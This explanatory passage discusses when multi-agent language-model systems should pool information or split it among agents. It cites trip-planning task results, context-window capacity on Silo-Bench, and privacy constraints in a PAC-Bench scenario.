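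Giving agents all the facts doesn't always produce the best result. Babu and colleagues generated a second set of tasks, about planning group trips. Averaged over 12 models, agents with all the facts and no discussion chose correctly 36.6% of the time, while agents with divided facts reached 49.8% after an ordinary discussion and 66.8% with the best controller. But the fully informed agents had no chance to catch mistakes through discussion. The tasks also fail the first condition for a valid split, because even the best model got only 52% right with all the facts.

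Agents' information is less often too large to pool than one might expect. Even the hundred lists held by Silo-Bench's largest teams fill only about a quarter of the tested models' context windows, and a window of a million tokens would hold about 3,200 such lists. For larger collections, a search tool can often find the few relevant passages, and ordinary code can sum a billion sales figures without a language model reading them. Splitting the text among agents makes most sense when the answer depends on all of it and requires judgement that code can't supply. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that search can miss connections between distant parts of a text.

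Privacy and ownership are stronger reasons to keep information divided between agents. Two companies in a PAC-Bench scenario can't merge their files just because an agent would work better with all of them.

Even then, there are options besides pooling everything or holding a conversation. The full-cost scheduling program pools how hard each slot would be to clear and leaves out the reasons. The owners could also let a trusted service read all the calendars and return only the chosen time. Both approaches work when everyone can agree in advance on which facts matter and who may see them. When they can't, because the relevant facts emerge only during the task or there is no service they all trust, the agents have to decide what to ask and what to reveal.
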